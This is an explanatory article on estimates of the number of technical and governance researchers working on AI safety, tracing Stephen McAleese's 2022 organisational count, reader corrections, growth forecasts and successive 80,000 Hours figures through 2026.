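# How many people work on AI safety: counts of technical and governance researchers

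## What the counts measure and the first rough guesses

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The people in it work at AI companies, universities, charities, think tanks and government agencies, and no register or professional body records who they are. Estimates of their number come from a few individuals, most of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good. Their figures range from about 30 technical researchers in 2017 to a "few thousand people" now focused on the most important challenges from AI. The larger figure comes from *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers.

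Those two numbers measure different things, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty. The answers to two questions depend on comparing them correctly: how fast the technical and governance sides of the field have each grown since 2022, and whether governance staff came to outnumber technical researchers after 2023.

### Technical work and governance work

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems safe by studying the systems themselves or the theory behind them. They include engineers at AI companies who trace how a model arrives at its answers, and mathematicians at non-profits who study what goals a very capable system might pursue.

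AI governance is work on the laws, policies, institutions and company rules that steer AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford described it as the study of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" for advanced AI, but the term now also covers carrying out policy and campaigning for it. People who work in governance include think-tank analysts who compare licensing schemes, civil servants who draft rules for AI developers, and lobbyists who press legislators to adopt those rules.

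Some jobs fit both descriptions. An evaluator at a government institute might test whether a new model can help a novice break into a computer network, and the results inform policy. Sorting by task puts the evaluator on the technical side, while sorting by employer puts them under governance. When the totals are only a few hundred, how one such institute's staff are classified can noticeably change the split between technical and governance researchers.

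The counts also usually define AI safety narrowly. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) defined it as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That excludes the safety of self-driving cars and most research on biased algorithms. McAleese separated technical research from "non-technical" research, which is slightly broader than governance and policy because it also includes work on the AI safety field itself, such as his own post.

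### People, full-time equivalents, staff and authors

Most of the people making these counts want to measure effort, so they try to count full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. In McAleese's example, two researchers who each work 20 hours a week make one FTE. A professor who spends one workday in five on safety adds 1 to a headcount but 0.2 to an FTE total. In the field's early years, whole teams were made up of such part-time work. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Seb Farquhar estimated the safety effort at OpenAI and Google Brain at the end of 2016 to be between 0.5 and 1.5 FTE.

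In practice, the term FTE is used more loosely than its definition allows. McAleese set out to list only full-time workers but reported the result in FTEs. A list that leaves out part-timers will fall short of a true FTE total, by an amount nobody has measured.

Counting everyone who works at a safety-minded organisation, by contrast, gives too high a number. State of AI (2021), an annual slide report by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, gives the share of staff who worked on long-term alignment, the problem of giving powerful AI systems goals that suit humanity. The highest shares were 42% at the AI company Anthropic and 36% at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), so counting all staff would have more than doubled the number of alignment researchers even there. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) lists about 30 alignment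 researchers at OpenAI and 100 who worked on making the systems more capable, so the error would have been larger at OpenAI.

Anyone counting also has to decide whether to include people whose work is only close to the research. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk in 2022, did not count himself, because writing about the problem is not working on it directly. He was unsure whether to count the operations team of a safety organisation. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), he left out people still training for a safety career and machine learning engineers who build AI systems. These choices are all defensible, but someone else could decide each of them differently.

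Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) collected several overlapping lists of researchers, with counts ranging from 37 to 778, a factor of 21, depending on whom they included. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, since late 2018; to his knowledge, 37 of them did such work full-time. A review of the literature published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field, held 778 names, though Leech warned that many had gone inactive or worked on other risks.

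### Why people count

People usually count AI safety researchers to judge how neglected the field is. The first people to work on a problem can choose the most promising work, leaving less of it for those who come later, so one more person is thought to add more when fewer people already work on the problem. McAleese made a strong version of this argument, in which the value of extra work is proportional to how neglected the area is. If that is right, a newcomer to a field of 100 people adds four times as much as a newcomer to a field of 400, and an error in the headcount distorts any career advice based on it.

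80,000 Hours judges a problem by its scale, how solvable it is and how neglected it is. Hilton's profile compared about $50 million spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020 with billions spent on making AI more capable. It also gave an estimate of around 300 people working directly on those risks.

Leech accepted the form of the argument but disputed its inputs. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and that some of them studied subjects, such as the transparency of trained models, that would help with long-term safety whether or not they intended it to. His formula for the relevant share of academic AI work starts with the share that is capabilities work overlapping with short-term safety, adds the share that is short-term safety work, and multiplies the sum by the fraction of short-term safety that carries over to the long-term problem. Nobody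 knows these quantities well, but academic AI is so large that even small values matter. If one academic in a thousand counted, that would add 84 to 103 people, about as many as most estimates then gave for the entire AI safety field.

Leech discounted such work by 80% because it was less well aimed. Critics in the comments thought the discount should be bigger, because the hardest problems in alignment need people who are actually trying to solve them. One pointed out that this reasoning makes almost any cause look crowded, and that a large academic literature on animals, for example, does not mean that animal welfare gets enough attention. Leech doubted that his result changed the field's priority, given how much more went into AI capabilities.

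The argument that an additional researcher is valuable because the field has few people also assumes that the newcomer can find something useful to do. McAleese noted that extra people speed up progress only if the big problems break into parts that teams can work on separately. Several of the early numbers also appeared in pieces that urged readers to join the field, and a small number helps that case. The numbers may still be right, but their writers had little reason to look for researchers they had missed.

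### The guesses up to 2022

Leech quotes one of the oldest figures, a 2017 estimate by the charity 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. The charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd later estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers that year, which is compatible with the earlier figure because that was only an upper limit.

Todd's number comes from a 2022 Twitter thread, which McAleese summarised. Responding to the claim that AI safety had become saturated, Todd multiplied about ten groups by about ten researchers each to get about 100 people, compared with more than 100,000 working on capabilities. That October, he commented under McAleese's post that the thread had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth, so the 100 is closer to a 2021 figure. Growth from 30 to 100 works out at 27% a year over five years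 or 35% over four, but both rates are only as reliable as the two guesses used to calculate them.

Staff counts at individual organisations offer a partial check on the figure of 30. According to Farquhar's AI Impacts post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit and then the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Anecdotal hiring information suggests that DeepMind had three or four FTE researchers. Adding the fractions at OpenAI and Google Brain brings the total to roughly 11 to 14. The rest would have had to come from university researchers on short grants and the new centre at Berkeley, which is plausible because the field was hiring that year.

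McAleese listed the next figure, about 50 people working full time on technical AI safety, as a Vox estimate for 2020, but it was published in 2018. It comes from Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), and CHAI (2018) noted the article's publication on 21 December 2018. Piper was reporting someone else's estimate and did not name the source, so the figure can't be traced further. Growth from 50 to Todd's 100 in 2022 works out to 19% a year if counted from 2018, compared with 41% if counted from 2020.

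McAleese's figure of under 100 for 2021 comes from a "presentation", the State of AI report, but omits the scope of the original count. Benaich and Hogarth found fewer than 100 researchers working on long-term alignment at seven leading organisations, some of them companies and some university labs, and cited their own research as the source. The report also describes smaller new groups, including Redwood Research with ten people, so the worldwide number could easily have been above 100. State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022) gives a figure of 300 safety researchers at large AI labs, alongside the previous year's "under 100". Part of the increase may reflect a change of category, because the 2021 tally expressly excluded safety work on nearer-term issues, while the later one refers to safety researchers in general.

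The last two estimates come from forum posts. On 30 June 2022 tlevin, in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, wrote that only 100 to 200 people did technical safety research full-time. A footnote bases this on the earlier estimates of "fewer than 100" in 2017 and "around 50" in 2018, 430 respondents to a survey of effective altruists who said they worked on AI, and close to 100 volunteers who led discussions on a technical safety course. tlevin knew that the survey figure included governance people and that most of the course leaders did not do technical research for a living, and called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate. The other post, a LessWrong essay against despair about alignment, mentioned a figure of about 150 in passing and gave no source.

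These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. tlevin relied partly on the 2017 and 2018 figures. A few months later, McAleese collected past estimates before making his own count organisation by organisation, and his list included both tlevin's range and the Vox figure it drew on. The guesses support only an order of magnitude, roughly tens of full-time technical researchers in 2017 and 2018 and somewhere between 100 and a few hundred by 2022.

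### The missing governance baseline

Almost all of these figures cover technical work only. There is very little comparable evidence on governance before 2022. Piper found "shockingly little in the way of policy planning" in 2018 but gave no number of people. The survey of effective altruists combined technical and governance work. Subtracting 100 or 200 technical researchers from its 430 respondents would not give a governance count, because respondents who reported working on AI may not have done so full-time.

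An early baseline exists for spending. Farquhar estimated that spending on AI safety doubled from $3.3 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016, while budgets for AI strategy, the forerunner of today's governance research, grew by about 20%. He suspected that non-technical work was harder to fund because the path into it was harder to lay out. But spending is a poor guide to headcount here, because some of the new strategy groups, such as a team at Yale on the global politics of AI, paid low salaries or none, and Farquhar left out everyone who worked on near-term AI policy. Governance was evidently smaller and growing more slowly in 2016, but he did not say how many people worked on it.

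A headcount that Leech made in about 2020 implies that about 150 people worked on strategy and policy, because he counted 300 people in the field and put half of them in that group. In 2022 other people in the field told him that the count had been far too high. He had counted 40 people at MIRI, for example, when the institute's research staff page listed nine. Leech answered that well-connected people had told him MIRI was larger than its page suggested, but he agreed that his numbers were out of date. The estimate of 150 is too unreliable to use as a baseline for later growth.

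tlevin's post has a postscript that bears on what came later. In May 2023 its author added a note withdrawing the conclusion. Most effective altruists early in their careers, the note now advised, should try to contribute to AI governance, because policy work had come to seem more tractable than before and alignment research less so.

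## Stephen McAleese's 2022 count

On 28 September 2022 McAleese published a count that listed technical and non-technical researchers in separate tables, with a figure for every organisation. He estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. His later work on the field's growth starts from these two numbers. Readers disputed many of the entries, especially those for governance.

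### How he built the list

McAleese made what he called an "organizational estimate". He listed the organisations he knew of that worked on AI safety, estimated how many people at each did so full time, and added up the results. For each organisation, he gave a central figure, lower and upper bounds meant to enclose a 95% interval, and a confidence grade of high, medium or low. He used "researcher" broadly, so the totals include engineers and analysts as well as research scientists.

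He used four kinds of source, which he ranked from most to least reliable: web pages that list an organisation's researchers, people who worked there, publications and forum posts, and LinkedIn's employee data.

Even counting from staff pages took a lot of judgement, because they give names and job titles but not how people spend their time. CHAI's website listed 40 people: two researchers, six research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. One reader thought perhaps six people there did recognisable alignment research. McAleese, who was willing to count students and interns as full-time researchers, lowered his figure only from 30 to 25. Applying the 36% share that State of AI reported for CHAI in 2021 to all 40 people would give about 14.

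For DeepMind and OpenAI he also counted authors. DeepMind tags its safety publications, so he could collect the distinct names on them, but he had to decide which OpenAI publications concerned safety. Counting authors includes people who helped with a single safety paper and leaves out full-time safety engineers who published nothing. He estimated that each company had 20 technical safety staff. His OpenAI figure is lower than the other 2022 list's count of about 30 alignment researchers, but higher than the five to ten people he later guessed had once made up its alignment team.

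The largest technical entry is a group of 80 people labelled "Other", who make up 29% of the technical total. In the first version of the post, McAleese had counted people who wrote on the Alignment Forum separately from the organisations. A reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that many of them already worked at places on the list. Kwa checked eight people who had written that year's top posts and found that McAleese had counted four or five of them twice. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and found about 80 people who worked at none of the other organisations.

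This group includes independent researchers, academics, master's and doctoral students, and people in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Hilton, who doesn't count trainees, would exclude some of them. McAleese puts the group at between 15 and 150 people.

### The totals and their range

The largest entries on each side were:

| Side | Organisation | Central figure | Range | Confidence |
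|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Other | 80 | 15–150 | Medium |
| Technical | CHAI | 25 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Technical | DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
| Technical | OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Technical | Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
| Technical | Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High |
| Technical | 16 smaller entries | 105 | 54–188 | Mostly high |
| **Technical** | **Total** | **277** | **99–558** | **Medium** |
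| Non-technical | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | 5–40 | Medium |
| Non-technical | Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| Non-technical | OpenAI | 10 | 1–20 | Low |
| Non-technical | DeepMind | 10 | 1–20 | Low |
| Non-technical | Other | 10 | 5–30 | Low |
| Non-technical | Rethink Priorities | 8 | 5–10 | High |
| Non-technical | 7 smaller entries | 28 | 19–68 | Mixed |
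| **Non-technical** | **Total** | **86** | **41–203** | **Medium** |

McAleese rounded the number of technical researchers from 277 to 300 and the number of non-technical researchers from 86 to 100, increases of about 8% and 16%. Before rounding, there were 3.2 technical researchers for each non-technical one.

McAleese considered his non-technical estimate weaker than his technical one, because technical research is more clearly defined and he had put more work into counting it. Entries he graded low-confidence account for 30 of the 86 non-technical researchers, but only 15 of the 277 technical ones. He also thought he had probably missed some organisations, which would make both totals too low.

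The non-technical list consists of think tanks, university centres, charities, a grantmaker and two AI companies. It includes no government bodies, and it leaves out most campaigners and lobbyists because he was counting researchers. So the number of people working on AI governance in the broad sense was probably higher than his figure.

The published ranges are wider than the individual entries justify. McAleese got 99 by adding up all 22 lower bounds on the technical side, and 558 by adding up all 22 upper bounds. The true total would be near 99 only if he had overestimated almost every organisation by about as much as he thought possible. He is far more likely to have guessed too high for some and too low for others, in which case the errors partly cancel.

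If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI could each be 15 too high, simple addition gives a joint error of 30, but the square-root rule gives √(15² + 15²), or about 21. Applied to his whole technical table, the rule gives a range of roughly 203 to 374. It narrows the non-technical range to about 70 to 128.

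These narrower ranges understate the uncertainty because the errors aren't really independent. Someone who counts interns as researchers at one university will probably do so at the next, which pushes all the estimates in the same direction. The ranges also make no allowance for organisations missing from the list. A fair interval for the technical total therefore lies between the two versions. Much of its width comes from "Other", which accounts for more than three-quarters of the combined squared error on the low side. Better information about people outside the main organisations would have improved the count most.

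### Corrections from readers

The first version of the post gave a total of 93 non-technical researchers. The next day, a commenter called Mauricio challenged eight entries that accounted for 65 of these, and thought the eight should total about 14.

Mauricio objected to the counts for several organizations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, does not focus on AI safety, so Mauricio would have counted only a few of its researchers. The existential risk initiatives at Stanford and Berkeley, SERI and BERI, seemed to have no full-time non-technical researchers. Two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, together had at most a few who focused on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, did more policy work and field-building than research.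 Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had about three FTEs instead of ten, and the company GoodAI's research plan did not mention policy or governance.

Those changes brought the total down to about 42. Mauricio then raised it to 55 by adding eight people at the research charity Rethink Priorities, which another commenter had noticed was missing, and about five at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

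McAleese replied that this estimate seemed more accurate than his own. Over the next few days he revised the list as follows:

| Organisation | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | 10 |
| SERI | 10 | 0 |
| BERI | 5 | 0 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 10 | 4 |
| CSER | 5 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | 0 (now technical) |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 |
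| DeepMind | 5 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | 0 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 0 | 10 |
| Three entries that did not change | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | **93** | **86** |

The total fell by only seven because McAleese cut 40 people and added 33. Some of the additions rested on little evidence. After a commenter remarked that OpenAI had more than five non-technical people, he doubled the figures for both OpenAI and DeepMind. For "Other", he looked at about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" and found about eight people who did not work at any organisation on his list, though Mauricio thought four was closer.

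McAleese and Mauricio never settled their disagreement over CSET. McAleese kept his estimate at ten because he saw a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 around them, with more than 20 publications so far that year, about half of them on AI governance. Mauricio had heard from someone trustworthy that well under ten of the centre's researchers focused on safety. Their counts for the Future of Life Institute differed because McAleese included everyone he found working on AI policy and governance, which made five people, while Mauricio included only researchers and found about two.

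Mauricio's figure of 55 corrects the original 93, which predates the increases for OpenAI and DeepMind and the new "Other" entry, so it isn't a corrected version of 86. It is fairer to apply Mauricio's remaining objections to the final list. With four people at CSET, four in "Other", three each at Epoch and the Leverhulme Centre, and two at the Future of Life Institute, the total is about 70. Any later growth rate for governance is higher if it starts from 70 instead of the rounded 100.

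The technical side changed less. McAleese lowered MIRI from 15 to 10, moved GoodAI's ten people across and added five at MIT. In February 2023, after a reader's suggestion, he added two university groups with five people between them, so the 2022 post's technical total of 277 includes an edit made five months later. He kept the Future of Humanity Institute at ten, although its website listed only two people in its AI safety group and most of the rest were scholars and affiliates. A reader thought four was about right. Using that figure and the same reader's estimate of six for CHAI would lower the technical total by 25, or 9%, compared with a 19% cut for governance if the governance total is 70.

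Benjamin Todd commented that his own latest estimate was also 300 technical researchers, though he thought it was more likely too high than too low. 80,000 Hours, which used the count as one of three inputs to its estimate, regrouped a few organisations and got 267 technical and 81 governance FTEs.

### The growth model and forecast

McAleese also estimated how fast the technical field had grown. He had no headcounts for earlier years, so he assumed that each group had grown linearly from zero in the year it began to its size in 2022. DeepMind, for example, had 20 safety researchers in 2022 and a starting date of 2012 in his table, so he estimated that it had added two a year and had eight in 2016. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals across all groups, which rose by about 28% a year from 2000. A separate curve for the number of organisations rose by 14% a year.

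No group in this model speeds up its hiring, so the total accelerates only because new groups keep joining. The 28% therefore mostly reflects when organisations began and how big they were in 2022. The Alignment Forum has a large effect because McAleese entered it as a group of 50 researchers that started in 2018.

The model estimates that MIRI had about 11 researchers in 2016 and DeepMind had eight. Farquhar's figures for the end of that year are seven for MIRI and three or four for DeepMind. If the model overestimates the size of the field in the early years, the field grew faster than 28% a year. But the model could also underestimate it, because the table omits groups that closed before 2022.

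The curve gives about 200 technical researchers for 2022, well short of the headline 300. McAleese did not explain the gap, but part of it comes from the table he used for the model, which adds up to only 237. The table still has some figures from before the corrections, including the 50 forum authors in place of the 80 "Other" researchers, and it omits GoodAI and three university groups. It also includes six groups, with 40 people, that began in 2022. Straight-line growth from zero in the founding year to full size in 2022 does not work for these groups, and without them the sum is 197.

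McAleese extended the curve to forecast 1,000 technical researchers by 2028. But in his conclusion he wrote that the number would grow from about 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires growth of only 16% a year. If the field started at 300 and grew by 28% a year, it would pass 1,000 in 2027. The post therefore supports dates from 2027 to 2030, depending on the starting point and growth rate used. McAleese gave only a broad range for past growth in organisations and researchers, 10% to 30% a year.

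McAleese expected growth to continue because funding was rising, progress in AI would make the risks more believable, and researchers would be able to experiment on systems closer to the ones they worried about. His forecast also depends on people continuing to start new organisations. If the groups that existed before 2022 had kept growing linearly, they would have added about 60 researchers a year and reached roughly 560 by 2028. When he repeated the count in 2025, he found more technical researchers than he had forecast for that year.

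McAleese also asked whether a larger field would produce proportionally more research. He used Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C / Xⁿ

Here Y is the number of people who publish X items, C is the number who publish exactly one, and n sets how quickly the numbers fall off. With C at 80 and n at 2.3, which fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and six wrote three. When he doubled C, the total number of posts doubled, and he concluded that output rises in proportion to the number of researchers. But the total had to double, because C multiplies every term in the formula. Output would rise this way in any field where newcomers were as productive as the people already there, and the forum data could not show whether they would be.

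McAleese had used Price's law in an earlier draft. Under this law, the square root of the number of contributors produces half of the work. In an August 2023 comment, he applied it again to a field of 400 people and thought it quite possible that 20 very productive researchers were making half of the contributions to AI safety.

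## The 80,000 Hours estimates from 2022 to 2026

80,000 Hours used McAleese's list as one of three inputs to an estimate it published at the end of 2022. The charity, named after the number of hours in a typical career, ranks the world's problems, runs a podcast and a job board, and advises people one to one. Many readers of its figures are therefore deciding whether to join the field.

Since 2022, 80,000 Hours has given three totals for people working on the worst risks from AI: 300, 400 and "a few thousand". The second, made four months after the first, was a better estimate of the same field. The latest covers a broader group of people, so the three totals can't be used to measure the field's growth.

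### The first estimate of 300

Benjamin Hilton made the first estimate in three or four hours for *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the profile of AI risk published in August 2022. His only source was the AI Watch database. For each organisation, he judged what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. The total came to about 300, with about two-thirds (roughly 200) in technical research and the rest (roughly 100) in strategy, policy research and advocacy. He thought there was a 90% chance that the true number was between around 100 and around 1,500.

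Some readers found 300 surprisingly low, and one asked why so few people worked on a cause that had been at the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton replied that he was counting strictly, and that the field had barely existed ten years earlier, with very few senior people to train newcomers. He also compared the figure with the size of the movement, which he estimated at up to about 10,000 engaged people, including one or two thousand focused on existential risk or the long-term future. He thought nearly everyone in his count belonged to that smaller group, because effective altruists had founded most of the organisations that called their work AI safety. If so, his total would miss people who did similar work elsewhere and had no contact with the movement.

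AI Watch makes such omissions likely because its coverage depends on whom a handful of people notice. Issa Rice built the site, and three other people, one of whom also funds it, have contributed data. Rice tracks people and organisations in the communities concerned with AI safety, alignment and existential risk, and calls a listing "mostly a sociological indication" that someone is associated with them. Being listed does not imply that the person's work makes AI safer.

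The database can also include too many people. When a company is trying to build artificial general intelligence and Rice can identify its safety staff, he tries to add only them. Otherwise he adds everyone, so users such as Hilton have to guess how many names to discard.

### Three methods and a total of 400

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its total to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and increased the technical share from two-thirds to three-quarters. Hilton explained the change the following month in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*. He had spent about two days on the new figure and described it as a "(hopefully!) improved estimate" rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. The new figure combines three estimates, all in full-time equivalents.

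For the first, he went back to AI Watch and looked up each organisation's total staff, its staff in 2022 and its number of researchers. This gave 196 technical people and 151 in governance and strategy. His quicker estimate in August had implied about 200 and 100, so the technical figure barely changed while the governance figure rose by half. Some of that rise may come from new entries in the database, but four months is a short time for so large a change. Much of it probably reflects different judgements about which policy staff worked on existential risk.

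The second method adapts Gavin Leech's 2020 estimate, which added a share of academic computer science to a headcount of safety organisations. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech wrote the relevant share of academic AI work as:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose 90% of academic AI work is on capabilities (C), 1% of that overlaps with short-term safety (CS), another 2% of the field is short-term safety work (S), and a fifth of short-term safety work carries over to the long-term problem (SL). The share is then (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2) + (0.02 × 0.2), or 0.58%. In a field of 90,000 academics, that is 522 people, or 104 after Leech's 80% discount for work that is less well aimed. SL appears in both terms, so doubling it doubles the result.

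Hilton sorted Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups, changed the academic fractions to fit his own definitions, and added an estimate for relevant academic work outside computer science. He estimated 580 technical people and 100 in governance. If the organisations contributed about as many technical people as in his other two methods, academics make up 313 to 384 of the 580. That is less than half a percent of the 84,000 to 103,000 academics Leech started from, so a small error in the fraction would move the total by hundreds.

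The governance figure is harder to reconstruct. Leech's headcount implied about 150 people in strategy and policy, so Hilton must have removed or reclassified some of them to reach 100. Hilton did not say how he treated the organisations with headcounts that Leech later accepted were out of date.

The third method uses a regrouped version of McAleese's list, with 267 technical people and 81 in governance. Hilton's ranges are close to McAleese's, so they too are wider than the individual entries justify.

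| Method | Technical (90% interval) | Governance (90% interval) | Total | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 | 44% |
| Leech's method | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 | 15% |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 | 23% |
| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** | **419** | **26%** |

Hilton combined the estimates with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work that is the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267, or about 312. For governance it is the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81, or about 107. The total is 419, of which technical work makes up 74%. Hilton's published figures round these to 400 and three-quarters.

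A geometric mean gives less weight to an unusually high number than an ordinary average does. Ordinary averages would have given 348 technical and 111 governance people, or 459 in all, and would hardly have changed the split between the two groups.

Hilton combined the intervals by assuming that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and that a guess is as likely to be half the true value as double it. He did not publish the steps in his post, but his answer falls between the results of two simple calculations. If the estimates all err in the same direction, the combined interval is about 146 to 1,083. If their errors are independent, it narrows to roughly 260 to 700. His interval of 200 to 1,000 is nearer the first, which is sensible because one person made the judgement calls in all three methods and many of the same organisations appear in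 each.

### Why the governance share runs from 15% to 44%

The AI Watch and McAleese methods give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but very different splits between technical and governance researchers. The 80 people in McAleese's "Other" group may explain part of the gap in the technical counts. Without them, Hilton's technical figure from McAleese's list would be about 187, close to the 196 he got by going through the AI Watch data organisation by organisation.

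That can't explain why AI Watch had 151 governance people and McAleese's list had 81. The most likely cause is a disagreement like the one between McAleese and Mauricio over think tanks and university centres, where many staff work on AI policy or on catastrophic risks in general but few work only on existential risk from AI. Counting half the staff at ten such places gives a very different total from counting a fifth.

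Leech's method has the lowest governance share because it adds hundreds of computer scientists to the technical side. It also fits least well with Hilton's decision to leave out work that reduces existential risk only indirectly, because Leech wanted to include academics whose research happened to help, whatever they intended. Hilton adjusted the fractions to fit his stricter definition, but the top of the technical range is still 1,848, more than three times as high as in either of the other methods.

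The total and the governance share both depend on which methods are included. Without Leech's method, the total falls to about 340 and the governance share rises to 33%, about the same share as in Hilton's first estimate. Without AI Watch, the total is about 480 and the share 19%. Without McAleese's list, they are about 460 and 27%. The move from two-thirds technical to three-quarters therefore depends on including the academics from Leech's method, and the older split is more suitable for anyone who would exclude them.

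All three methods give fewer governance staff than technical staff in 2022, though the gap in AI Watch's figures is small. If each range is lognormal and the technical and governance errors are independent, AI Watch's figures alone leave roughly a one-in-three chance that governance staff were already the larger group. Combining all three methods lowers that chance to between 1% and 10%, depending on how far they share their errors. The chance is lower still if an estimator who counts one group generously also counts the other generously. Assuming a governance minority in 2022 is therefore fairly safe, but its exact size is uncertain.

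Hilton had little reason to estimate the share precisely. He wanted to know whether the field was small enough to call neglected, and he thought that neither the change from 300 to 400 nor further work on the estimate would alter anyone's decision. That is reasonable for career advice, where 300 and 600 people lead to much the same conclusion. Measuring the growth of governance from a base of 107 requires more precision than he was trying to provide.

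### Who counted, and the 770 support staff

Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on the problem. He excluded trainees, as well as engineers who built AI systems that were not mainly for safety research. He included only time spent on potentially existential risks, which ruled out most work on AI ethics and the safety of present-day products. He also left out people whose work might affect AI risk indirectly, such as by improving how institutions make decisions, preventing war between great powers, or building the effective altruism movement.

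These rules probably reduce the governance count more than the technical count. A civil servant who drafts rules on biased hiring software, or a diplomat who works on relations between the United States and China, is not counted even if the work later turns out to matter for catastrophic risk. Technical work has borderline cases too. Two researchers might run the same experiment on how a language model stores facts, one to prevent an AI takeover and the other to make a better product. Hilton would count the first and probably not the second, although the results would be equally useful.

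Hilton also seems to have applied the rule about trainees unevenly. McAleese's "Other" group included members of training programmes, and removing everyone who was still training would probably have lowered the count by more than a few people. But Hilton's total from that list is only slightly lower than McAleese's own.

Hilton separately estimated the number of operations, management and other support staff, which he called complementary roles. For the organisations where AI Watch had enough data, he divided the number of staff in 2022 by the number of researchers, averaged the ratios, and applied the result to the whole field. He got 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357, and 80,000 Hours rounded the estimate to 800. The lower end can't be right, since two people could not run payroll, hiring and offices for a field of 400 researchers. It probably comes from his choice of a normal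 distribution for the ratio, which allows unrealistic values when the data are so scattered.

The central figure works out to about 1.8 support staff for every person working directly on the problem. Adding them to the 419 gives nearly 1,200 people in 2022. McAleese counted 1,100 in 2025, but under a narrower definition, so the lower number doesn't mean the field shrank. Hilton didn't split the support staff into technical and governance, so they can't be assigned to either group.

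### Two meanings of "300"

80,000 Hours still uses the number 300 for 2022, but in two different senses. In its technical career guide, *AI safety technical research*, the number refers to "around 300 people" working on technical approaches alone, which agrees with the combined figure of 312. The footnote gives an interval of 76 to 536, but that interval comes from the AI Watch method, which has a central figure of 196.

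In October 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) announced an article that replaced Hilton's. 80,000 Hours' current main profile of AI risk, *Loss of control*, puts the whole field working on catastrophic risks from AI at "about 300 people" in 2022. That was the charity's total in August of that year, which it had raised to 400 by December.

The profile then cites McAleese's 1,100 for 2025. Taking both numbers at face value gives 3.7-fold growth in three years, while starting from 400 gives 2.8-fold growth. Hilton's revision would account for the entire difference between these growth figures.

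80,000 Hours has described growth in AI governance work but has not put a number on it. In late summer 2024, the charity moved governance and policy above technical research in its career ranking. In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, it reported "a particularly large increase" in the number of available governance roles and said it knew of many people with technical track records who were choosing to move into governance. It added that when it first recommended the path, there were very few such jobs, and most involved researching new ideas.

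This is good evidence that governance was hiring quickly by 2024, from an organisation that follows the job market closely. It is weaker evidence about headcount, because vacancies measure how many people employers want to add, and a small field can advertise more jobs than a large one. The same update called governance "a less developed field" than technical safety and described the boundary between them as blurry, with some work fitting either label.

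### The current claim of "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours now thinks that 1,100 may be too low and that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. It first published this view in February 2026, describing people who focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. Its current profile repeats the estimate but describes them as "working on major AI risks", and adds that not all of them focus specifically on AI systems that seek power. Neither version gives a method, a range or a split between technical and governance work.

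The 1,100 figure is said to be too low because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. McAleese's criterion was slightly different. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), he explained that he included organisations that focused on safety or contributed significantly to it, whether in research, governance or advocacy. The figure may still be too low, because he could only include organisations he had found. A commenter thought that dozens were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the commenter named.

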